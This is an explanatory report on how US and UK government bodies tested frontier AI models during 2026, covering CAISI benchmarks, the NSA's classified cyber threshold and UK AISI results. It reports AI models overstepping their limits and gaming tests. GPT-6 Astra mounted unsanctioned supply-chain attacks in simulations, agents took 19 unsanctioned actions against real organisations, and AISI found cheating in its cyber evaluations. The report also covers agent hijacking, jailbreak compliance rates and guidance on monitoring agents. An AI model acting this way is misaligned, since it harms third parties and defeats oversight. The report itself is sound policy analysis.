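| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32%, partly estimated | 71% (GPT-5.5) |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39% | 71% (GPT-5.5) |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | The Last Ones | 17 of 32 steps on average | 28.5 steps (average of the strongest US models) |

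The gap was much smaller in other subjects. In CAISI's December report, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93 per cent on a set of advanced school mathematics problems, compared with 92 for GPT-5 and 82 for Opus 4.

#### How far behind?

To combine such different results into one figure, CAISI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

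pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

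In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched American models only two months old. Each side could have chosen tests that suited it, though CAISI said in its report that it had committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand. Some of those benchmarks were not public, so developers could hardly have trained their models on the answers. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

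That is a good answer to the charge of picking favourable tests. It is less useful to a foreign institute that wants to repeat the measurement, because the institute can't obtain the private tasks without CAISI's help. The size of the lag also depends on how CAISI weights the subjects. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched an American model from December 2025 overall, but on cyber tasks alone it matched one from February 2026. A government worried about hacking would therefore see a lag of about four months rather than six.

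#### Hijacking and harmful requests

The security results are easier to use outside the United States. An AI agent is a model that acts for its user with tools such as email. Attackers can try to hijack an agent by hiding instructions in what it reads. In CAISI's tests, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading US models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and stole their users' login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, which is wording designed to get past a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models.

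A ministry in any country could use these figures to decide whether to let a DeepSeek agent read its email, but they go out of date quickly. Less than a year later, none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. It also resisted an automated system that kept generating new attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the closed American models.

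GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It turned down most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, but never refused any of the 10 tasks that asked it to build exploits without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the US models. These results show only how easily someone could misuse the model by prompting it, without first removing its refusals.

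In the GLM-5.2 security tests, CAISI also ran the American and Chinese models under different conditions. It ran the American models with their companies' protective filters on, as the public would use them. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers and warned that the developers' online services might give different results. The comparison is fair for an organisation that plans to download GLM-5.2, but less informative for one that uses it through Z.ai's service.

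#### Politics, price and the charge of bias

CAISI also tested whether models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions. For the first report it used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, and the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the US ones. In a later test with more questions, Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when users wrote in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The breakdown by language makes the results more useful to other countries, since a Mexican school would learn that the problem hardly arises in Spanish. But CAISI published no equivalent score for agreement with the positions of the American or any other government, so a neutral country cannot use these results to identify the least partisan model.

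CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek covered price and popularity, which have more to do with competition than with safety. It found that an American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35 per cent less on average than the best DeepSeek model at a similar level of performance. It also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January. Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The report itself called Chinese models "adversary AI", as the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) noted.

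In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, software developer Eric Hartford called the report a political hit piece and said it contained no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft. NIST's summary does not report finding any. But an agent that obeys a stranger's instructions is dangerous even if its developer meant no harm, so his criticism does not undermine the hijacking result. His objection is stronger against Lutnick, who used evidence of weak security to argue against foreign AI in general.

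CAISI's later reports also make it harder to argue that staff adjusted their measurements to suit the minister. In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. A body that only wanted to promote American products would have little reason to publish this. The GLM-5.2 report dropped price and political content and concentrated on capabilities and security.

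The Kimi K3 report came closest to a warning that any country could use. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by 27 July 2026, and nobody could recall them once released. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before that date. Kimi K3 completed the entire simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so the two institutes concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly protected organisations by itself once given initial access. They also cautioned that their overall cyber estimate rested on ExploitBench alone.

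### Who held the standard in May 2026

CAISI set the government's methods for unclassified tests, with help from the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies. Neither its mission nor NIST's account of the company agreements included a limit on how capable a model could be. The developer of the hacking model in the earlier example would have set that limit itself.

CAISI also led the unclassified testing, but evaluators from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed for classified work. Biden's memorandum had given the NSA the lead on classified cyber tests and the Department of Energy the lead on tests for nuclear risks. The defence department separately tested models for its own use.

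No government body decided whether a model could go on sale. CAISI could tell a company that a model was dangerous, but the company decided what to change and when to release it. The centre also didn't have much protection from ministers. Lutnick gave it a new mission in 2025, and the government removed its director in April 2026. A tester in that position can give honest advice, but it would find it hard to stand by a finding that the administration opposed.

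Control over the results was the least balanced part of the arrangement. Developers and government agencies saw the test results for unreleased American models, while allies and the public depended on what CAISI or the company chose to tell them. CAISI did publish detailed scores for Chinese models, but no rule required it to keep publishing, and it stopped later in 2026.

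## The United States since June 2026: a classified cyber threshold and the NSA

Until June 2026, the US government tested models for hacking ability without setting a level that called for special treatment. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed a group of officials to choose such a level through a classified process and gave the final decision to the Director of the NSA.

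Trump called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the final text closely follows a draft Politico published on 22 May. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with an unreleased model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but the signed version gives it up to 30.

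### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) matters most to AI developers. It gave three officials 60 days to do the work: the Treasury Secretary; the defence secretary, acting through the NSA Director; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks. They had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director, a White House official), the president's assistant for science and technology, and the Commerce Secretary (through the Director of NIST). NIST was therefore only an adviser. The text does not mention CAISI, although the centre led the government's unclassified tests.

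Under clause (a), the three officials develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The end of the clause assigns "such a determination" to the NSA Director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the science assistant, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. This second list does not include NIST.

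In cryptography, Congress had made NIST the decision-maker and the NSA its adviser. Trump reversed those roles for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The older laws concern the security of the government's own computer systems, so they do not obviously prohibit this change.

Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. A model that crosses the threshold falls under the scheme in clause (b), which is voluntary for developers. The order does not forbid anyone to release a covered model.

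Clause (b) sets out a voluntary framework with three steps. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The two can then choose those partners together. The partners get the model early to strengthen their defences. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of such partners.

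Suppose the laboratory with the hacking model joins the scheme and submits the model, and the NSA finds that it crosses the threshold. Government testers then have up to 30 days with it before partners such as a power company and a bank receive it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. The 30 days are counted back from the release to these partners. Clause (b) does not specify how long the developer should then wait before releasing the model to everyone else.

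The choice of partners matters commercially as well as for security, because a firm with early access can fix its systems or build products before its competitors. De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* in August that roughly 100 organisations had such access and that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

Clause (c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. A developer can therefore refuse to take part, and the NSA cannot use section 3 to block a release. The Congressional Research Service points out that a dangerous model could escape review if its developer declined to take part.

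The government can still apply pressure in other ways. Wilson Sonsini notes that the president can demand information from companies under existing law, and that a covered model would be a strong candidate for export controls. De Mooy describes a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models during the summer under an export control order. Clause (c) limits what officials can do with section 3 but leaves these powers intact, so a developer deciding whether to volunteer has to consider them.

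### What the NSA Director decides

The phrase "such a determination" is ambiguous. The previous sentence requires the officials to determine a threshold, so the phrase may mean only that the NSA Director sets the level. But that sentence also mentions designating models, and clause (b) uses "determine" to refer to whether a particular model is covered, without specifying who in the government decides. The Director may therefore set the level, apply it to each model, or do both.

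If the Director only sets the threshold, a civilian body such as CAISI could still test a model and rule on it, provided its staff were cleared to read the threshold. If the Director only applies the threshold, the three officials share responsibility for setting it. If the Director does both, one intelligence official controls two of the four parts of holding a standard.

Most commentators assume that the Director at least decides on individual models. Wilson Sonsini and Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) both read the order this way. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the NSA a gatekeeper and says the Director's determination is final. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the text as giving the Director both powers, and objects that no outside experts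 are in a position to catch mistakes.

That last reading seems most natural, because the order names nobody else who could rule on a model. If it is right, the weakness differs from the one in the Dual EC case, where NIST had the authority but lacked the expertise to question the NSA's advice. The NSA now has both the expertise and the authority, and NIST has no formal part in the decision.

The order is also vague about what a developer can do if it disagrees with a finding. It sets no deadline for an answer and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Wilson Sonsini concludes that a developer would have little chance of challenging a finding because the record is classified and the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities".

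### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep the tasks in a cyber benchmark secret. Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy and a critic of the order, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. The tasks could also involve software flaws that haven't been fixed, or techniques the NSA has learned from watching foreign hackers. And developers who knew the tasks could train a model to fail them and stay below the threshold.

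By contrast, Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that officials are unlikely to be hiding a working safety test, because it is doubtful that anyone yet knows how to certify a model as safe. It suggests that the review is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on what is coming, which could help with both cyberattack and cyberdefence. Any government would want to keep that advantage private.

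This explains the secrecy well, but it also weakens the case for treating the threshold as a safety standard. A head start in cyberattack gives the United States an advantage over its rivals but does not by itself protect the public. An official in another country could not tell from a model's designation whether the NSA considered the model dangerous or wanted to use it.

### What secrecy costs

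The first loss is that outside researchers cannot replicate the NSA's tests. Two Microsoft researchers could expose the possible back door in Dual EC because NIST had published the standard. If the NSA's benchmark contains a mistake, such as a task that a model can pass by a trick, outside researchers will not be able to find it. CAISI also kept some of its tasks private, but its reports on Chinese models included enough detail for readers to check part of the work.

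Secrecy also limits public comparison. A hospital choosing between two models cannot look up which of them is covered, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government's threshold is stricter than the limits developers set for themselves and publish.

Classifying the threshold also makes international agreement harder, because countries cannot adopt a common threshold unless all of them can see what it is. Suppose that UK AISI found that a model could take over a simulated company network in six attempts out of ten, and wanted American officials to agree that this was too many. Those officials could not say publicly whether the model was above or below their own threshold. They might tell British colleagues with the right clearances, since the two countries' intelligence agencies work closely together, but they could hardly tell every country that took part in an AI safety summit.

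Ropes & Gray warns that foreign developers who submit a model to an American intelligence agency may raise security concerns in their own countries, which could divide US and non-US developers. Hickok thinks that very few governments will trust the NSA to certify the AI systems they use, and that allies will look for alternatives to American models.

Her main objection concerns accountability at home. When the US government judges the safety of medicines or cars, it publishes criteria, takes comments and keeps records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. Under Executive Order 14409, she points out, officials need not give Congress an unclassified summary, and researchers and smaller companies cannot find out how the NSA set the threshold or whether the agency applies it consistently. Developers without security clearance may not even learn the result for their own model.

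Hickok's comparison with medicines has limits, because a published hacking test might help an attacker in a way that a published drug trial doesn't help a poisoner. Congress can also conduct oversight even if the order doesn't provide for it. But her objection doesn't depend on publishing the test tasks. De Mooy points to export controls, for which the government has for decades published thresholds, such as encryption key lengths, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A company could measure its product and know whether the rules applied.

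Hacking ability is harder to express as a number than the length of an encryption key, and a score on a secret test means nothing to people who cannot see the test. The government could still describe the threshold in words, for example as the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. This would help attackers very little, and other governments could discuss it. The security case for secrecy is therefore strong for the test tasks but much weaker for the general level of ability that the threshold describes.

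### The June memorandum

Three days after signing the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 on the government's own use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, its main aim is to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. The systems they adopt must be reliable, controllable and lawful. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agencies were also to deepen their partnerships with AI companies and help guard the companies' models and data centres against foreign adversaries.

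Trump gave that protective work to the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA, which acts through its AI Security Center. This work could include joint testing with companies. Under Biden's memorandum of October 2024, the civilian institute led the unclassified tests and received other agencies' results. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that the new memorandum's section on AI threats mentioned security officials but not CAISI.

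The NSA judges how dangerous the models are and helps protect them from theft, but the memorandum also gives it an interest in using them, because it belongs to the national security community that is supposed to adopt them quickly. A model that is very good at hacking is attractive to adopt for the same ability that makes it a concern when the agency assesses its dangers.

### An instruction to stop publishing

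The same article, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. In the reply quoted in the article, a White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work but did not address the instruction.

According to these sources, Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed to give security a bigger part in model testing. Other officials complained that the new group would repeat work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI argued for keeping CAISI's powers, while advisers such as David Sacks worried that heavy testing by any agency would slow deployment. The sources also said the White House had made CAISI take down its May announcement of new testing agreements. CAISI continued to test models internally.

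If officials gave the instruction, CAISI did not stop publishing immediately. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, and NIST released it on 17 July. The joint report with UK AISI on Kimi K3 followed a few days later. Officials may have relaxed the instruction or made an exception for foreign models, but they have not explained why publication continued.

The assessments stopped after July, as far as NIST's public pages show. The joint report was still the newest model assessment on NIST's news list in mid-November. Members of Congress began asking in August why the assessments had stopped, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The halt also limits what is known about American models, because CAISI's reports on Chinese models gave scores for their American competitors.

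### A finished framework that the public cannot read

On 3 August the White House announced that the voluntary framework was finished. An official said the work had met its deadline and talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. The White House still declined to publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Officials had not said when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

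Officials had decided that the document did not need to be classified, so the security case for keeping it secret is weak. The document may explain who tests a model, what "such a determination" means and how the government may use what it learns. Three companies with a commercial interest in the answers have seen at least a draft, but the public and most other developers have not.

In September, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished and that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or say whether they had taken part. Companies can volunteer the information, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". Outsiders can tell from this that a review took place, but not whether the NSA designated Astra as a covered model or what the testers found.

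It is also uncertain how many models the scheme will cover. Semafor relays a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that the reviews would cover only US developers' top products and leave out cheaper AI software. However, DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported on 27 August that the NSA's deputy director wanted access to all AI models but did not say which companies were taking part in the programme.

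Testers have an innocent reason to want more than the covered models, because they cannot know that a model is below the threshold until they test it, and results from weaker models help them see how quickly capabilities are growing. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, and early access could help it do so. The order calls for "appropriate" limits on how the government uses and discloses what developers give it, but does not specify them. Officials have not published any limits they may have agreed on.

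A related worry concerns software flaws that a model discovers during a test. Section 2 of the order creates a clearinghouse, run by the Treasury in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, to find and confirm such flaws and help distribute fixes. This is a safeguard, but the order does not require the NSA to send the clearinghouse the flaws it finds in its classified tests.

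### The Super Intelligence Force and CAISSI

In September Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, and agencies changed their names to match. NIST had renamed its general page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017) by 30 September 2026. By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI and keep the United States ahead. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names its four leaders. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it. The others are Emil Michael, the defence department's chief technology officer, and two officials from outside the security agencies: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott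 Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. In November the White House told the Associated Press that Trump had formally established it.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy institute, told the news agency that the choice of Clayton and Michael shows that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter. He fears that secrecy and presidential discretion will crowd out privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. Ferguson's appointment weakens that concern somewhat, because the Federal Trade Commission is a consumer protection agency. But an intelligence chief leads the Force, and none of the four leaders comes from NIST or the Commerce Department.

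CAISSI is poorly placed to provide a counterweight. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre had no permanent leader. Officials had dismissed one director in April within days of hiring him, and his successor had resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also serves as the centre's acting director. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

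Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. The informality of the reported arrangement increases the risk to the centre's independence, because no published rule sets out what the White House may ask for or alter.

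The companies are also arranging more of their own checks under a voluntary accord that Trump and leading AI companies agreed to in late September. Independent auditors will assess whether the companies' systems work as intended. The companies can limit what such evaluators see, or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked in the Associated Press article what role that leaves for government testing. A public tester could examine the auditors' work, but only if it had the staff and authority.

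### The October guidance on incidents

CAISSI still contributed to public guidance. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which the National Law Review describes in detail. CAISSI worked on it with CISA and the NSA's AI centre, by then called the Super Intelligence Security Center. The guidance is voluntary and mainly concerns organisations that train or test AI agents on long tasks with little supervision.

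The three agencies defined an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach the operator's limits or human oversight. The AI system is the source of the problem, rather than the target, as a computer system is in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. If an attacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies count its actions as instructed, so the definition doesn't cover them. The Associated Press mentions an agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. That would be a control incident only if neither the operator nor an attacker had told the agent to send the tip and sending it significantly breached the operator's limits.

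The ten practices cover an incident from preparation to reporting. Operators should give agents as little access as possible and expect them to find any gap in the controls. They should also plant decoys that raise an alarm when an agent leaves its permitted area, and keep agents away from the monitoring software. After an incident, they should shut down the agent, pause similar ones, preserve the evidence and restart only after checking that the new controls would have caught the problem. If the incident happened during training, they must also take care not to teach the model to hide its behaviour when they repair it.

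This guidance covers models acting on their own, a risk that Lutnick had left off the centre's list in 2025. It also shows that the NSA can contribute to a civilian document that foreign institutes and companies can read, criticise and copy. However, the guidance only recommends practices and contains no capability threshold or test results. Under its last practices, companies that have met their legal reporting duties can also share details of incidents and near-misses with both CAISSI and the NSA, so the civilian centre would not depend on the NSA to pass them on.

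### Who held the standard in December 2026

The table compares the arrangements in May with those at the end of the year.

| Role | May 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | CAISI wrote the methods for unclassified tests. Developers set their own limits. | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA created a classified cyber benchmark, and the NSA Director has the final say on the threshold or its application. Developers still set their own limits for release. |
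| Testing | CAISI led unclassified tests, with help from security agencies. | CAISSI may still lead unclassified tests. The NSA has a central part in the classified cyber tests, but the government has not published who runs them. |
| Deciding | No government body ruled on models. | On most readings, the NSA Director decides whether a model is covered. Developers still decide whether to release it. |
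| Controlling the results | Agencies and developers saw results for unreleased models. CAISI published reports on Chinese ones. | Developers receive classified assessments "as appropriate". CAISSI has published no new model assessment since July. |

The formal change is narrower than the headlines suggested. The NSA now makes a decision about one kind of risk in a voluntary scheme, and that decision does not stop a release. In late November, CAISSI's mandate on NIST's website still gave it the lead on unclassified evaluations, including those for biological and chemical weapons. The laws on cryptography standards have not changed either.

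In practice, the civilian side lost more than this. In May, a foreign official could read a CAISI report, question its choice of tests and compare its scores with other evidence. By December, the government had its first official threshold for dangerous cyber capability, but a foreign official could not find out what the threshold was, which models had crossed it or whether the testers had measured them well.

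## The United Kingdom: a civilian institute with a security mandate

Britain added "security" to its institute's name more than a year before Trump gave the NSA Director a say over AI models. UK AISI nevertheless published detailed results on hacking in 2026, including for leading American models. It can do little about a bad result, because no British law lets it delay or prohibit a release.

### The renaming of February 2025

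Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* noted that the UK and the United States had refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration days earlier. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

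Ministers did rule out two subjects, bias and freedom of speech. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament ten days later that the team's work did not centre on either and that his department dealt with such issues elsewhere. The department ran the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and an AI assurance programme meant to ensure that the wider economy adopts AI responsibly. He did not say that either programme would test unreleased models for bias, which an institute with early access could do.

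Kyle also said that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". But when the government launched the institute in November 2023, it promised to examine social harms such as bias and misinformation as well as extreme risks such as loss of control. The official remit therefore narrowed in 2025, even if the testers' main work stayed the same.

Kyle also added a criminal misuse team to research crime and security jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry, including how to stop abusers from using AI to make child sexual abuse images. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Lutnick did not mention risks from the models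 themselves when he gave the US centre its new mission less than four months later.

### How defence and intelligence take part

In his letter, Kyle wrote that the institute's scientists work closely with staff at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI. Such capabilities have both peaceful and military uses. A model that can plan an experiment with a virus, for instance, might help a vaccine researcher or someone making a weapon. Dstl's scientists are well placed to judge whether a model's answer on such a subject would work in practice. Kyle did not say whether they write the questions, run the tests or see models before release.

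More is publicly known about the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority for cyber security. UK AISI measures what models can do, and the NCSC turns the findings into advice for businesses. The two bodies have also published joint work on using AI for cyber defence and on how people should report weaknesses in AI safeguards. In October 2026 ministers asked them both to work with the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport on ways to contain incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

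But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which has the same conflict of interest as the NSA over unknown software flaws. Neither Kyle's statements nor UK AISI's reports on its cyber tests explain who would be told if a model found a flaw during a British test, or how quickly the software's maker would hear about it.

The government has revealed much less about the institute's other partners. Kyle named the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) but did not describe what it would do for the institute, and he mentioned "the national security community" without listing its members. The US government was more open, since NIST named every agency that initially joined the TRAINS Taskforce.

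However, ministers have not given any of these partners a formal veto over UK AISI's work or the final say on its findings. The institute can also afford its own experts, with an annual budget that Mint's *AI oversight* puts at about £66 million. The institute has designed its own hacking tests, so it can check the NCSC's opinion against its own evidence, which NIST could not do with the NSA's advice on Dual EC. It probably depends more on Dstl for weapons science, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

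### Cyber results in public

UK AISI has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023, and in 2026 it published results for several of the strongest models. Its main test is The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network that it and CAISI later used to test Kimi K3. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. A model starts with access to the network and instructions to attack it, and must complete 32 steps to take it over. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

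In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag problems, which no model could solve before April 2025. It failed a separate simulation called Cooling Tower, which includes computers that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office systems, so the result does not show how well it would attack the industrial ones.

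Anthropic then supplied a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version took over the company network in six of ten attempts and completed Cooling Tower in three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the company network in three of ten. A test of an early version can therefore badly understate the capabilities of the version a developer eventually releases under the same name.

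Neither network had active defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended organisations by itself once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. In July the institute also reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. It defines cheating as going outside the task or breaking the testers' rules.

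#### How fast hacking ability is growing

UK AISI measures progress over time using a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given chance of success, based on how long the task would take a human expert. The institute timed experts on more than a third of its shorter hacking tasks and used estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's results to calculate the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 80 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

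In February 2026 the institute estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate it would grow nearly sixfold in a year. The institute's November 2025 estimate was a doubling every eight months, or just under threefold growth in a year. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did better than either trend predicted, but the test could no longer measure them well. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Both models worked within a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which the institute keeps low so that it can compare new models with old ones.

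#### Chinese open-weight models

In July the institute examined how long freely downloadable models take to gain the same hacking skills as closed models, which matters to anyone defending a network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with earlier closed ones. Testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged from problems for people with little security training to those for experts with more than ten years' experience.

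GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about as well as one released five months before it. In the simulation The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, but the institute gave this result less weight because it has only a few such simulations. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed models by six to ten months, so defenders now have less time to prepare.

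GLM-5.2 was also cheaper to run than the two Claude models in the comparison. A full-length attempt at the network attack cost roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the Claude models. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost only $1.19 but did not get as far. Safeguards rarely interfered with the tests.

CAISI used its own tests and also put GLM-5.2 about four months behind on cyber skills. The two institutes work together, so their results are not fully independent. But anyone can compare their published figures, which isn't possible outside the US government for results from the NSA's classified benchmark.

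#### GPT-6 Astra

On 28 September the institute published results from its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to the entry in the institute's list of posts (AISI, 2026). In such an attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install, and so reaches many victims at once. The targets were simulated maintainers of open source software, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

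Nobody had authorised Astra to carry out those attacks, so the test measured both whether the model could hack and whether it stayed within its instructions. An engineer would call the second a safety question, and the institute was still studying safety after dropping the word from its name.

In its *Incident Report*, AISI also disclosed that agents in one of its own routine cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. The testers had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* counts 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with no known harm. In October the institute described changes to its security and a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. If a tester working in secret had the same accident, outsiders would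 be much less likely to hear about it.

### What stays inside government

The institute publishes scores, the general design of its tests and the weaknesses of its methods. Its reports omit the attacks the models wrote, which could help criminals. A foreign official can therefore judge the method and compare the scores, but cannot repeat the tests without the institute's help.

It also delays some results that contain nothing an attacker could use. The estimate that hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months stayed internal from February until May 2026. The 2025 figures on open-weight models stayed internal until July 2026, when the institute published its first analysis of the subject. Both show roughly how long a defender has before dangerous skills become widely available, so businesses could have used them while they were new.

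The institute did not explain in either report why it had waited or who had approved publication. It may have wanted more evidence, or the NCSC may have wanted time to prepare its advice. The institute's agreements with developers could also limit what it publishes about their models. Kyle promised in 2025 to share its research with allies but did not say which allies would get the unpublished part. A minister who disliked a result could ask the institute to delay publishing it, and outsiders would struggle to tell that delay from an ordinary one.

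### Social harms and military use

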